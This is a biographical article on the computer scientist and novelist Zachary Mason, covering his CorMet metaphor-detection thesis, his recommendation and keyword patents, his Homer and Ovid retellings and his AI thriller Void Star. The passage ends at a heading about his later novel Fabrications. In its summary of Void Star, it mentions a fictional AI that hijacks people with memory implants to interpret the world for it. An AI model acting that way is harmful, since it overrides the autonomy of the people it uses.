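# Zachary Mason: computer scientist, novelist and commentator on AI

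## Education, doctoral research on metaphor, and work in industry

Zachary Mason (born 1974) is an American computer scientist and novelist who has written four books. *The Lost Books of the Odyssey* (2007, revised 2010) retells Homer and *Metamorphica* (2018) retells Ovid, while *Void Star* (2017) and *Fabrications* (2026) are about artificial intelligence. Before these books, he wrote a doctoral thesis on a program that finds metaphors in text, and he was already working in the technology industry when a small press published his first book through a contest.

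Mason grew up in Silicon Valley. In *Artificial Intelligence & Climate Change*, an interview for the magazine Electric Literature, he told Morgan (2017) that he had wanted to work on AI since he was about seven, when he lay in bed thinking how cool it would be to teach a computer to talk. He began studying AI at 19. Accounts of his college years differ. *Zachary Mason*, a 2017 profile from Santa Maddalena, an Italian writers' residency, lists Bard College at Simon's Rock, a Massachusetts college that took students before they had finished high school. A May 2017 interview in Berkeleyside, a local news site, lists a bachelor's degree from Harvey Mudd College in California. Both are probably right, since many Simon's Rock students left after two years and finished elsewhere, and starting college early would fit Mason's remark to Morgan that he entered graduate school early.

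Graduate school disappointed Mason. He had expected people devoted to working out how the mind computes, but found "reasonably smart people who were professional publishers of papers." He received his doctorate from Brandeis University in 2002. His adviser was James Pustejovsky, a computational linguist at Brandeis, according to the thesis record reproduced on the bibliographic site Meta Guide.

By the time a journal version came out in March 2004, Mason had an Amazon e-mail address, though the paper still listed his affiliation as Brandeis. Based on patent filings, he almost certainly worked next at Efficient Frontier, a search-advertising firm. In May 2017 Berkeleyside described him as Vice President of Research and Development at Intellus Learning, an education software company. Older biographies, from at least as early as 2017, mention an unnamed "Silicon Valley startup", which may be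 the same firm. Grove Atlantic, his current publisher, names no employer in its biography, *Zachary Mason*, and its page for *Fabrications*, published on 1 December 2026, describes him only as "author and computer scientist". The most recent report naming his employer is therefore nine years old, and it is unclear whether he still works in the industry.

### The problem CorMet addressed

A conventional metaphor is an established pattern in ordinary language that describes one thing in terms of another. English speakers talk about cash flow, frozen assets and drowning in debt without feeling they are being poetic, and all of these phrases treat money as a liquid. The linguist George Lakoff argued that such patterns are everywhere, have structure and matter to thought. He and two colleagues compiled a catalogue of them by hand, the Master Metaphor List (1991).

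Earlier programs for handling metaphor also relied on knowledge entered by hand. Dan Fass's Met\*, from 1991, stored the fact that "drink" takes an animal as its subject and a liquid as its object. Given "the car drinks gasoline", it detected that a car is not an animal and searched for a more general pattern that fit, roughly "a thing uses an energy source". This method works, but such systems ran on only a few examples. In *CorMet*, Mason (2004) tried to extract the patterns from large amounts of text, with WordNet as the only hand-built resource. WordNet is an electronic dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so that water falls somewhere under substance.

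CorMet looks for metaphors by analyzing verbs' selectional preferences, their tendencies to take certain kinds of noun in certain roles. For example, "pour" usually takes liquids as its object, but in financial writing it mostly takes money. One such verb is weak evidence, but if many liquid verbs take money in financial texts, while "spend" and "invest" never appear with liquids in laboratory texts, there is probably a metaphor that maps liquids to money.

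### How the program works

The user supplies two subject areas, or domains, and a list of keywords for each. For the metaphor of money as a liquid, Mason used FINANCE ("stocks", "bonds", "arbitrage" and so on) and LAB ("beaker", "precipitate", "molarity"). He chose LAB because people describing laboratory work often mention liquids and usually mean them literally, while few people write web pages about liquids themselves and chemical-engineering articles are too technical.

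CorMet then queried Google with random combinations of two to five keywords. Other queries added a verb, such as "attacked OR attacking" with "bonds", "Dow" and "investment". The program left out "attack" and "attacks" because those forms are more often nouns. A query could return 10,000 links, of which CorMet fetched and analysed at most 3,000. Mason checked a random 100 documents per domain by hand and judged about 75% of them relevant. The parser that extracted subjects and objects from the documents was also error-prone.

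The program then finds the verbs characteristic of each domain. It reduces words to stems, divides each stem's frequency in the domain by its frequency in general English, and keeps the 400 verb stems with the highest ratios. The LAB list includes "oxidiz" and "titrat", and the FINANCE list includes "amortiz" and "refinanc". The program discards stems that rank high in several domains, such as "download", because they are characteristic of the web in general.

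CorMet applies a stricter rule when it compares two domains. A verb belongs to a domain only if it is at least twice as frequent there as in general English and at least one and a half times as frequent as in the other domain. "Pour" is 23 times as frequent in LAB as in general English and 3 times as frequent in FINANCE, so it counts as a laboratory verb. Financial writing so often describes money as pouring that a test against general English alone would have made "pour" a finance verb too, and CorMet would have missed the metaphor.

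The program now has to learn what each verb prefers, and for this Mason took over formulas from Philip Resnik's 1993 thesis. Take one grammatical slot, say the object of "pour". P(c) is the probability that a noun picked at random belongs to category c, and P(c|p) is the probability that a noun in that slot does. The strength of the slot's preference is

S(p) = Σ P(c|p) · log [ P(c|p) / P(c) ]

summed over all categories. Here is a toy case with invented numbers and only two categories. Suppose liquids make up 10% of nouns overall but 90% of the objects of "pour". Then the strength is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If "pour" took liquids 10% of the time, like any other slot, both logarithms would be zero and so would the strength. A verb such as "exist", which will take nearly anything as its subject, comes out low.

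A second formula divides that total among the categories, giving each a "selectional association" with the slot. In the toy case, liquids score 1.98/1.76, or about 1.12, and everything else scores about −0.12. The scores add up to one, and a negative score means that the category appears in the slot less often than expected.

The formulas require categories, but the text contains only words, many of them ambiguous. Resnik's solution, which is crude but works fairly well, is to split each noun's credit evenly among all its senses and their ancestors in WordNet. "Bank" in the object slot therefore gives some credit to rivers as well as to finance, but over thousands of sentences the right categories collect more credit than the wrong ones.

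The raw results were still too fine-grained to compare. In military texts, "assault" strongly favoured fortifications over social groups as its object, while "attack" did the reverse, though the two verbs mean much the same. WordNet also has no single entry for all liquids, because the lowest category that includes both water and bodily fluids is "substance", which covers solids too. Mason therefore grouped categories that tend to occur with the same verbs, then grouped the groups. This left 54 clusters for LAB and 67 for FINANCE.

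After clustering, CorMet computes what Mason calls polarity, a measure of which domain supplies language to the other. To compare liquids and money, for example, it finds the verb slots that most strongly prefer liquids in LAB and measures how strongly the same slots prefer money in FINANCE. It then finds the slots that prefer money in FINANCE and measures how strongly they prefer liquids in LAB. Polarity is the first figure minus the second. Here the first is high ("pour", "flow", "freeze") and the second is close to zero. Subtracting also removes some false positives. The people who sit are chemists in laboratory texts and bankers in financial texts, but this only reflects who appears in which documents, and the polarity is zero.

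The last factor is systematicity, the number of other strong mappings that occur with a given one. "Capital flowed into the new company" treats money as a liquid and the company as a container, and the two mappings support each other. CorMet combines the factors into one confidence score, giving polarity half the weight and systematicity and the number of supporting verbs a quarter each. Mason acknowledges that these weights are guesses.

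### Money as a liquid

CorMet compared the top 20 concepts from each domain, 400 pairs in all. The winner was liquid → income, with a score of 0.56 and 61 supporting sentence patterns, in which investors pour cash, profits evaporate and stocks melt. It is the result Mason was after, and the program got there by counting, with no notion of what money or water is. (He would later class this whole style of AI as pattern recognition and deny that it understands language.)

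Among the runners-up, liquid → institution scored 0.55, but it is a mistake. The parser could not distinguish "the company dissolved" from "the acid dissolved the compound", and in any case it is solids that dissolve. Liquid → information, at 0.54, was a pleasant surprise, since information does flow and nobody had asked about it. Container → institution is also sound but scored only 0.35. The mistaken mapping therefore scored just 0.01 below the best one and well above a sound one, so the score is a poor guide to which mappings to believe.

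### The test against the Master Metaphor List

For a broader test, Mason took thirteen metaphors from Lakoff's list and gave CorMet the relevant pair of domains for each. Only metaphors with concrete subjects on both sides qualified, about a fifth of the list. This excluded important ones such as "events are actions".

| Metaphor on the list | Best mapping CorMet found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Money is a liquid | liquid → income | 0.56 |
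| Treating illness is fighting a war | military action → medical care | 0.40 |
| Investments are containers for money | container → institution | 0.35 |
| Love is war | feeling → military unit | 0.34 |
| Emotion is a fluid | liquid → feeling | 0.25 |
| Economic harm is physical injury | harm → loss | 0.20 |
| Effects of humor are injuries | weapon → joke | 0.18 |
| Love is a journey | travel → feeling | 0.17 |
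| Society is a body | body part → organization | 0.14 |
| People are containers for emotions | container → person | 0.13 |
| Theories are fortifications | none | 0 |
| Machines are people | none | 0 |
| Bodies are buildings | none | 0 |

Mason counted ten successes out of thirteen, or 77%, but added that the number "must not be taken too seriously", because the sample was small and he was the judge. The warning matters because he accepted every answer CorMet gave; the three failures were the cases where it produced nothing. He judged some of those answers generously. "Institution" does not mean quite the same thing as "investment", and the arrow for "love is war" goes in the wrong direction, from feelings to military units, unless the printed table has an error.

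Two of the failures came from the web pages used as source text. Many of the pages that Google returned for architecture were about zoning and building policy, and many of those for theory were calls for papers or university department rules. These administrative documents contained little metaphor linking the two subjects. The paper does not explain the failure on "machines are people".

CorMet's richest results were in medicine, where it mapped fortifications to illness, as if treatment laid siege to disease, and matched most of what Lakoff's list includes under fighting a war. It missed the idea that a cure is a victory and death a defeat, because "win" and "lose" are too common in all subjects to stand out as military words. It also made a nonsensical mapping from fortifications to drugs because the parser confused subjects with objects.

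Mason also tested whether CorMet would find a metaphor between any two domains. He ran it on six arbitrary pairs, including finance with the body and laboratories with theory, and got a polarity of zero each time. This is some evidence that CorMet avoids false positives. But one of the pairs was medicine and society, and people do say that societies sicken and heal, so at least one zero looks like a missed metaphor.

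### The same arithmetic in industry

In October 2003, a few months before the CorMet paper appeared, Mason filed a patent application on guessing what shoppers like. The follow-up, *Processes for assessing user affinities for particular item categories* (Mason, 2011), lists him as sole inventor, living in Seattle. Its approach is recognisably that of his thesis, applied to shoppers instead of verbs.

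An online catalogue is a hierarchy of categories, like WordNet. Each time a shopper interacts with an item, the system splits credit evenly among all the categories above that item. In the example figures, a purchase is worth 10 points, a review 9, adding to the cart 5 and a view 1. The system turns each shopper's totals into a probability distribution and compares it with the distribution for all shoppers. The formula, in the granted text on Google Patents, is relative entropy, which CorMet also uses to measure a verb's preference. The vocabulary carried over too. The CorMet paper uses the word "choosiness" for a verb's slot, and the patent describes a shopper with high relative entropy as "somewhat choosy or idiosyncratic".

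The comparison is meant to stop a shop from recommending bestsellers that everyone has already heard of. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that poetry gets 30% of one shopper's credit and 3% of everybody's. Its score is 0.3 × log₂ 10, almost exactly 1. If thrillers get 30% of that shopper's credit and 30% of everybody's, they score zero, however many the shopper buys. The patent is evidence of what Mason invented at Amazon, but not that Amazon ever used it.

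The filings for Efficient Frontier come from 2005 and 2006. According to ClickZ's *New Search Marketing Player Applies Portfolio Theory*, the company used ideas from financial portfolio management to run advertisers' keyword campaigns on search engines. Advertisers bid on search terms, and the bid helps decide where an advertisement appears, so they benefit from knowing which terms are worth bidding on. Mason (2006), in *Keyword effectiveness prediction method and apparatus*, proposed training a machine-learning system on terms with known click and sales rates, then using it to predict the rates for new terms. Mason (2006), in *Keyword characterization and application*, described a method for determining whether two terms are related. It sends each term to a search engine, counts the words and phrases in the resulting pages against a reference body of text, and compares the two profiles.

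These filings identify the inventor only as Zachary Mason of Palo Alto and don't mention novels or Brandeis. But the second method is close to the front end of CorMet, and the first application contains a remark that could have come from the thesis: colour words combine with clothing words to make plausible search terms ("yellow pants"), but not with software ("yellow msword"). Selectional preference is the same idea applied to verbs. Patent Leaderboard's *Zachary Mason* also lists the Amazon and advertising patents, six in all, under one inventor, though such a site may just be matching names. The latest patent is dated December 2019, but it has the same title as an application filed in March 2006, so its date is weak evidence of where he was working by then.

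### CorMet's later standing

Mason did not go on to an academic career in the field. The ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in computational linguistics, lists only CorMet on its page for Zachary J. Mason. An undated listing on Meta Guide shows 84 citations for the paper. Work that cites Mason includes Julia Birke and Anoop Sarkar's clustering method for spotting nonliteral language and a neural network for recognising similes by Lizhen Liu and colleagues.

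Eric Baumer and colleagues, who looked for metaphors in communities of blogs in 2008, observed in a passage excerpted by Meta Guide that CorMet was built to extract known mappings between domains chosen in advance. This is a serious restriction, because somebody has to suspect that money is a liquid before the program can confirm it. Mason chose the domains in all thirteen test cases. The lucky result with information shows that the program could find something unplanned, but only within a pair of domains that a person had already picked.

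Selectional preferences also overgeneralise, because they register any odd pairing of verb and noun, whether the cause is a metaphor, a second literal meaning or a parsing error. The polarity test removes some of the non-metaphorical pairings, like the sitting chemists, but it did not remove "dissolve".

Language models have since replaced most of these methods. In 2026, a researcher looking for metaphors will usually give a model the text and annotation instructions, or train it further on human-labelled examples, and have it mark the metaphorical words or name the two domains involved. The model needs neither keyword lists nor WordNet, and it can judge a single sentence, which Mason did not design CorMet to do.

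## The retellings of Homer and Ovid, and how they were published

Mason wrote *The Lost Books of the Odyssey* while working full-time, around the time of the patent filings, and told nobody about it. When he finished, he looked for an agent and "failed utterly", he told Berkeleyside. The agents did not even send rejections. He then entered the manuscript in a contest run by Starcherone Books, a small press in Buffalo, New York. The judges read the entries without knowing who wrote them, and the novelist Carole Maso made the final choice. Mason was the contest's fourth winner, in 2006–7, according to the press's 2010 post on Now What, *Who is the Next Zachary Mason?*

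The first edition has a 2007 copyright, but The Brooklyn Rail's *The Trojan War Will Take Place* (2008) dates its publication to March 2008. It got a few good reviews but little other attention until the New York Public Library shortlisted it for the 2009 Young Lions Fiction Award, a prize for American writers aged 35 or under. Mason turned 35 that year, so he only just qualified. Grove Atlantic and BookBrowse's *Book Summary and Reviews of The Lost Books of the Odyssey* both misdate the shortlisting to 2008. Publishers Lunch names Mason among the five finalists for 2009, along with Rivka Galchen and Salvatore Scibona, and the 2008 list in Publishers Weekly's *Young Lions Finalists Announced* (2008) has five other writers.

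After the shortlisting, the large New York publisher Farrar, Straus and Giroux bought the book. Its president, Jonathan Galassi, worked with Mason on a revised edition, which came out on 2 February 2010. Two days before publication, it was among Amazon's 200 best-selling books, and copies of Starcherone's first printing were selling for over $100. The revised edition became a New York Times bestseller and, according to Macmillan, also won the California Book Award for Fiction.

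### The professor of paleomathematics

Starcherone published the book as a hoax. In an introduction and an appendix, a scholar called Zachary Mason explains that the *Lost Books* are a real ancient text, that they survived only in cipher, and that he has broken the cipher. He mentions some earlier successes. In one, which Dempster (2010), in *The Lost Books of the Odyssey, by Zachary Mason*, quotes at length, he finds a page of scribbles among Talleyrand's papers, decodes it as a list of questions from Napoleon, and reports that it later sold at auction for $262,144. (That is two to the eighteenth power, so the price is probably a joke too.)

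A biography at the back of the novel, among the notes on typesetting, describes Mason as the John Shade Professor of Archaeocryptography and Paleomathematics at Magdalen College, Oxford. Neither subject exists, and John Shade is the poet in Nabokov's *Pale Fire*. According to the biography, Mason also spends part of his time on Ogygia, Calypso's island in the *Odyssey*. The real Mason was not a cryptographer, but he did work with computer code. *A Liar's Yarn* (Taoka, 2012), a study of how the novel adopts the *Odyssey*'s storytelling techniques, points out that Odysseus lies about himself in much the same way, choosing false identities close enough to the truth that he can play them.

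Galassi thought all this kept readers away from the stories, and called it "protective layering" that Mason did not need. The revised edition has only a short preface about a papyrus from Oxyrhynchus, an ancient Egyptian rubbish dump where many real papyri have been found. It also has a true biography, which identifies Mason as a computer scientist specialising in AI.

Mason's publisher persuaded him to use his real biography, and he then regretted it. In *Computational Mythologies*, a 2010 interview with BLDGBLOG, he explained that he had mentioned AI because it seemed a good hook, but that it affected how people read the book. The interviewer had just remarked that parts of it felt like the output of a demented AI program. Mason asked whether that thought would have come up without the biography, and the interviewer conceded that perhaps it would not. Mason had considered announcing that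 the AI researcher was a different Zachary Mason, whom he had met through misdirected e-mail.

He was only partly right about the cause. In April 2008, when the only printed biography was the false one, The Brooklyn Rail attributed the book in part to a "nerdy obsession with Homer and combinatorial mathematics". The first edition had a footnote in modular arithmetic, which would make people think of computers whoever the author claimed to be.

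### Variations on a few images

The revised edition has 44 chapters, most only a few pages long, which do not form a plot. Each is another version of something in Homer, and many contradict one another. Mason builds them from what he calls the "primes" of the story, the handful of images that he thinks have made it last: a man lost at sea, an endless war behind him, a home he longs for and cannot reach, the ogre in his cave, the Sirens, Scylla and Charybdis. He does not include the suitors' conversations in Ithaca. Mason argues that the *Odyssey* is still powerful when reduced to a synopsis, and doubts that the same is true of *Lolita* or the *Inferno*.

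Mason often keeps an image and changes the facts behind it. In *The Lost Books of The Odyssey* (Mason, 2010), Odysseus comes home to find that Penelope has given up on him. He decides that a malevolent god must be showing him a false Ithaca and that the real one is still hidden at sea, so he runs away, putting his home out of reach himself. In "The Myrmidon Golem", Achilles has died of a snakebite on the heel before the war begins, so Odysseus builds a replacement out of clay, which fights superbly but sometimes kills Greeks. "Blindness" gives the cyclops's side of the story. In "The Iliad of Odysseus", the hero is a coward who becomes a bard and composes the stories that make his reputation.

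The chapter that BLDGBLOG's interviewer calls "Agamemnon's Fortress" is structured like a fairy tale. The Greeks have nothing to build with except their ships' timbers, so they dig their base into the sand in front of Troy. Agamemnon, humiliated by a city he cannot take, orders his three wisest counsellors three times to explain everything in the world, and each answer is shorter and denser than the last. In an ordinary fairy tale the three rounds would take about the same time, but Mason explained that here the progression is exponential. If, to take invented figures, the rounds took one year, ten years and a hundred, everyone who had come to fight would be dead before the third ended. Meanwhile the base grows into a city and then a network of cities, each dug beneath the ruins of the last, because the Greeks have a superstition against clearing collapsed chambers. By the end, the Greeks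 are still digging even though Troy, half a mile away, is empty.

"Record of a Game" is a mock essay arguing that the *Iliad* is a chess manual. In its account, chess spread from India to Greece, where each piece acquired a name and a character. Masters had to memorize certain model games, and they attached tags to the pieces as memory aids. Later readers who had forgotten the game mistook tags such as "fleet-footed" Achilles for poetry. The theory also explains some of the dullest passages in Homer, since the catalogue of ships becomes the opening and the long lists of who killed whom become exchanges of pieces in the middle game. In the *Odyssey*, the players have gone home and one piece is trying to get back to its square. The theory resembles real scholarship, as the classicist Milman Parry argued in the 1920s and 1930s that such epithets helped poets compose aloud. Mason told BLDGBLOG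 that however mad a theory of Homer one invents, some credentialed scholar has devoted a career to it.

### The program that ordered the chapters

The chapters had no plot to fix their order, so Mason at first had a program choose it. He tagged each chapter with a few broad themes, such as "time", "the gods" and "revenge", and defined the best order as the one in which neighbouring chapters share the most themes. He wanted every chapter to feel connected to the next, but in a different way each time.

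In an invented example with four chapters, "Raft" has the tags gods, time and memory; "Bow" has gods and revenge; "Beggar" has revenge and deception; and "Loom" has deception, time and memory. An order scores one point for each theme a chapter shares with the next.

| Order | Shared themes at the three joins | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raft, Bow, Beggar, Loom | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| Bow, Raft, Beggar, Loom | 1 + 0 + 1 | 2 |
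| Raft, Beggar, Bow, Loom | 0 + 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Raft, Bow, Loom, Beggar | 1 + 0 + 1 | 2 |
| Bow, Raft, Loom, Beggar | 1 + 2 + 1 | 4 |

A computer can try all 24 orders of four chapters, but forty-four chapters have about 10^54 orders, so it has to search. The obvious method is to start with any order, swap two neighbouring chapters and keep the swap if the score goes up, but this can miss a better order. From the top row, the three possible swaps give the next three rows, which all score lower. The search stops at a score of 3 and misses the order in the last row, which scores 4 and is only two swaps away.

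Simulated annealing, the method Mason used, avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse order. In the standard version, the chance of accepting a swap that lowers the score by d points is e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program lowers as it runs. At T = 1 it accepts a one-point loss 37% of the time, so it will soon move from the first row to the second, and from there swapping the last two chapters gives the best score. At T = 0.2 it accepts a one-point loss less than 1% of the time, and by then it mostly keeps what it has found. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets atoms settle into a better arrangement than sudden cooling.

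Mason didn't like the order the program produced. He realised that he had other rules in mind, some of which he could not formalise, and arranged the book by hand. He alternated long and short chapters and looked for neighbours that "rhyme". He also wanted the early chapters to teach the reader the game of recombining Homer, and the late ones to break it with oddities like the chess manual. The program could not have found that progression, because its score depends only on which chapters are adjacent and would be the same if the whole book were reversed.

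The program's tags seem to have survived in the first edition, where Mason printed a few words, such as "Doubles, Revenge", under each chapter title. The fake introduction presents these words as decryption keys. Taoka lists eleven of them, including all three themes that Mason gave BLDGBLOG as examples, and traces them to the chapter headings in Italo Calvino's *Invisible Cities*. The revised edition omits the tags.

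Mason had already given up an even stricter scheme, for a separate book that he later folded into this one. Every story was to be an island whose features were dictated by a table of elements. He worked through the combinations for a while but could not finish. Plans like this are in the spirit of Oulipo, a group of writers and mathematicians founded in Paris in 1960 whose members write under formal constraints. Georges Perec, its best-known member, wrote a novel without the letter e. Mason said he had always been drawn to Oulipo because it combines his two lives, as a computer scientist and a novelist, but he thinks only a few of its works are brilliant and more of them are like musicians' practice scales. He concluded that it makes "a good starting point but not a good finishing point". Harry Mathews, an Oulipo member, admired Mason's book, and the bookseller Powell's still carries his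 praise for the first edition.

The revision cut the most Oulipian chapter, "Endless City", which had closed the first edition. It has nine sections and two plots. In one, Agamemnon accuses Odysseus of sneaking into Troy, and in the other, Odysseus sneaks into Troy. Each section is a story that someone tells in the previous section, and each continues the plot from two sections back. Counting by twos through the nine sections and wrapping around at the end gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 1 again, so the two plots form a single loop. With eight sections, they would have stayed separate. Taoka thinks this chapter best represents what Mason was doing with Homer's narrative methods, and considers its removal the most prominent cut.

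### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers were delighted. Michiko Kakutani of the New York Times called the book "ingeniously Borgesian" in a review that Grove Atlantic still quotes, and Adam Mansbach, writing in the same paper's book review, praised the book's prose. Some reviewers had doubts about the apparatus and whether the chapters made a whole.

Steve Donoghue reviewed the first edition in *Many Voyages Home*, for Open Letters Monthly. He found the writing spellbinding but the hoax unoriginal and distracting, and compared the hoax to the dispatch box in which writers of Sherlock Holmes pastiche keep finding Watson's lost manuscripts, "only with algebra". He quoted the footnote on the structure of "Endless City" and asked whether everybody was still enjoying themselves. Galassi evidently felt much the same, since the revision removed most of what Donoghue complained about, but it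 kept the chess chapter, which Donoghue had wanted cut.

The revision did not settle whether the book was a novel. "This book is not a novel," wrote a reviewer for The Rumpus who otherwise loved it, and who saw a series of vignettes, or possibly poems, before deciding that the label did not matter. Dempster also thought "novel" the wrong word, but because the book had too much in it for the term. The reviewer for KGB Lit made the more damaging complaint that because every story is self-contained, the themes repeat without developing. By the middle of the book, this reviewer was hurrying through each story to get to the twist. The criticism applies to Mason's hand-made order as much as to the program's, because shared themes can smooth the transition between neighbouring stories without giving readers a reason to continue. The classicist Daniel Mendelsohn, recommending *The Lost Books of the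 Odyssey* on Five Books, allowed that some of it works and some of it doesn't.

### *Metamorphica*

Mason returned to myth in *Metamorphica* (2018), which retells 53 stories found in Ovid, Homer and the Greek tragedians. According to The Spectator's *Ovid's last laugh*, he mainly took from Ovid the habit of lifting what he liked from older sources and reinventing it. Mason's Midas, for example, melts down his treasury and invents money instead of having a golden touch.

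Most of the characters tell their own stories. A note in italics gives the traditional myth, so Mason can begin in the middle. His Arachne is already hanging from her rope when Athena lifts her up, and the story is over in two paragraphs. Mason told Michael Valinsky of Kirkus Reviews that myths, in the form that has survived, are "sort of schematic" and hint at a literature he wishes existed. In "Epistolary", Ovid writes from exile to the emperor Augustus, but the letter never arrives. Couriers pass it along for centuries until all the copies in circulation are corrupt, though a few have by chance come to resemble the original again.

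Mason arranged this book as a star map. Each story is a star in a region belonging to Aphrodite, Athena, Zeus, Nemesis, Dionysos, Apollo or Death, and lines join related stories into constellations. One links the sculptor Pygmalion, who makes a woman called Galatea, with the cyclops Polyphemus, who loves a sea nymph with the same name. This scheme is looser than the ordering program and suits the material better, because it can connect a story to any number of others, not just the ones before and after it.

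Reviewers disagreed about *Metamorphica* more than they had about the first book. Kirkus Reviews' *Metamorphica* gave it a star and judged it more ambitious than the first, which it called a warm-up. Zak Salih, in The Kenyon Review's *Change Agent* (2019), admired the first-person voices and the melancholy, and noticed that a river of black water runs through many of the stories. Natalie Haynes, a classicist and author of novels based on Greek myth, was more critical in the Guardian, where her review was headlined "mish-mash of Graeco-Roman myth". The Spectator Australia's *Myth-making from ancient to modern* (2018) had a milder headline, which said that the book "doesn't quite live up to Ovid".

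## The fiction about artificial intelligence: Void Star and Fabrications

Between his retellings of Homer and Ovid, Mason published *Void Star* (2017), a thriller in 77 short chapters about AIs that people depend on but cannot understand. In the novel, AIs write most of the world's software and design buildings, yet hardly anyone can communicate with them. Mason had already described the draft in much the same terms to BLDGBLOG in 2010.

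The title of *Void Star* comes from the programming language C++, in which "void*", pronounced "void star", is a pointer that holds a memory address but doesn't specify what type of data is there. The people in the book are in roughly the same position, since they know where something is without knowing what it is.

### Irina, Thales and Kern

Void Star takes place in the 22nd century, when the sea covers New York and has turned San Francisco into an archipelago. The very rich live well past 100 in protected enclaves. Most other people live in slums called favelas, which cheap drones enlarge every night by laying new concrete over the old.

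In *Excerpt from 'Void Star'* (Mason, 2017), which contains the novel's opening chapters, Irina Sunden earns her living by working out what AIs are thinking. She gives her profession on a customs card as "computational translator". An implant behind her forehead records everything she experiences. Only a few dozen people ever got this kind, and fewer than ten are left. Most people with memory implants died, so the technology was never developed further, which is why a society that depends on AI has so few interpreters.

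Matt Hilliard, who reviewed the novel for the online magazine Strange Horizons, quotes the scene in which Irina examines a troublesome AI. At first she sees only static on her phone. When she adjusts some filters, the static becomes a dully glowing cloud, which up close consists of intricate glyphs flowing across the screen. She compares them to distant rain and to fraying DNA, then remembers, as she always does, that "language won't suffice here". Hilliard wants to know what the filters are filtering, and why an AI's thoughts should look like glyphs at all. Mason could presumably have made up an answer, but he leaves his readers knowing as little as everyone in the book except Irina.

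In *Void Star*, programs can think or chat, but not both. Irina also meets one that only chats, a cartoon librarian on the screen of a driverless taxi, which welcomes her to San Francisco and asks where she wants to go. She knows exactly how little inner life it has, and switches it off.

The plot begins when Cromwell, a software billionaire about 150 years old, hires Irina to find out why one of his AIs is behaving oddly. He wants to live forever and also wants the memories in her implant. Meanwhile, according to Publishers Weekly's review, *Void Star* (2017), a powerful AI is hijacking people who have memory implants so that they can interpret the world for it.

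Thales is the son of a Brazilian politician. An assassin's bullets killed his father and destroyed part of his own brain, and an implant took over its work. In his first chapter he collapses on a beach in Los Angeles and the implant turns itself off. He wakes in a hospital room to find that he can no longer remember the shapes of the waves, and a surgeon wants to ask him some questions. Later his therapy sessions include secret recordings of Irina talking to Cromwell. Some characters in the novel are reconstructions that run on computers and do not know it, and this chapter already hints that Thales may be one of them. (He has also been reading a great many books on number theory, which is what Mason thinks an AI would choose to do with its time.)

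Kern, who has no implant, is an orphan who learned to read, to fight and to admire samurai from a broken educational laptop he found in a landfill. Someone hires him to steal a phone. He makes the mistake of answering it, and the caller turns out to be Akemi, a woman trapped inside an AI. Mason told Morgan that he got the idea for Kern from a friend's description of *A River Runs Through It* as a book about what happens to a person who does nothing but fly-fish. When Mason then read the book, he found that it was nothing like his friend's description.

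### Frankenstein, Pinocchio and Solaris

In *What Fiction Gets Wrong About AI* (2017), an essay for his publisher's online magazine, FSG Work in Progress, Mason says he thinks nearly all fiction about AI has one of two plots. In the Frankenstein plot, the machine rebels, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. In the Pinocchio plot, it wants to be human, like Commander Data in *Star Trek*. Mason finds both "a little banal" and objects that they assume a machine intelligence would care about the things people care about, such as power or human feeling. As an analogy, he notes that he had lived near a crow for some time without wanting to build a nest.

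Mason's own model for AI is Stanislaw Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961), about a planet whose ocean seems to think. Generations of scientists waste their careers trying to explain the huge structures that form and dissolve on its surface. They sometimes glimpse part of a goal or a process, but people and the ocean have no shared frame of reference, and Lem never solves the mystery. An AI on this model can be useful or lethal without being anybody's enemy. In a Wired article that survives as a GotchaMobi repost, *Void Star*, Charley Locke reported that Mason sees the people who misuse AI for very human ends as the villains.

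Memory also links Lem's novel to *Void Star*. Lem's ocean makes copies of people from the scientists' memories, including the main character's dead wife, and nobody can tell whether it means this as a gift, an experiment or nothing at all. Mason's AIs are interested in memory too, but one of them has a practical reason, which makes it easier to understand than the ocean. It wants help understanding the world.

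Hilliard thought the ending made the AIs still less inscrutable. He approved of their inscrutability, because a neural network develops around a specific task and need not share the general reasoning and language that people are born with. But to explain what has happened, Mason humanises two AIs and lets them talk to the human characters. Hilliard found this "a bit disappointing" in a book whose most unusual feature was an unknowable AI. The criticism is fair by Mason's own standard, because a thriller has to reveal who did what and why, and an AI with a motive the reader can grasp is no longer much like Solaris.

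### The reception of *Void Star*

Reviewers admired the prose, but several found it excessive. Willamette Week's *Zachary Mason Writes Science Fiction the Way Proust Writes Romance* (2017) called it "drunk with detail", mostly as praise. Kirkus Reviews' *Void Star* gave the novel a starred review but judged parts of it overwritten, and Publishers Weekly said that readers patient enough to get through the description would find the ending satisfying. PopMatters' *‘Void Star’ Stands Out As Unique and Accomplished Sci-fi* also warned that the book took some effort to read.

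Wired, which had published Locke's admiring article in April, put the novel on its summer reading list in May but said that the plot "may leave you scratching your head". Mason had intended something like this. In his essay for FSG Work in Progress, he explained that all the necessary information is scattered through the text, that he never sums it up, and that the only character who has all of it does not last long. He thinks a story that explains everything feels like a riddle. He wrote the chapters out of order, starting with one in which Kern meets some black ships at sea, before he knew who Kern was or where the ships were going. He worked out the plot afterwards to connect the images he already had.

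That is a reasonable defence against Wired, but it does not address Steven Poole's criticisms in his Guardian review. In an excerpt on Book Marks' *Void Star* review page, Poole calls the novel enjoyable but complains that a character will die dramatically and then turn out to have been only a copy. He also found that once the storylines meet in virtual spaces, everything becomes "ethereally confusing and abstract". Readers can tolerate confusion for a long time, but it is harder for them to worry about characters who may have been copied.

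Almost everyone compared the novel to William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the best-known cyberpunk novel, in which a washed-up hacker works for a hidden AI. Hilliard meant the comparison as both praise and criticism, because *Void Star* does well what Gibson had already done but could not be as startling the second time. Mason rejected the cyberpunk label. He told KCRW, a public radio station in California, that the book was literary fiction with elements of science fiction, and he wrote in his essay that it was concerned with its characters' inner lives, whereas *Neuromancer* deliberately was not. He also called it, "in some subtle ways", a redaction of Virginia Woolf's *Mrs. Dalloway*.

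Another critic excerpted by Book Marks liked the strange parts of the novel best and thought the conventional action plot threatened to drown out "those quiet stories that his remarkable machines are telling themselves". Mason had been trying for years to write a whole book of such stories.

### From "The Machine Edda" to *Fabrications*

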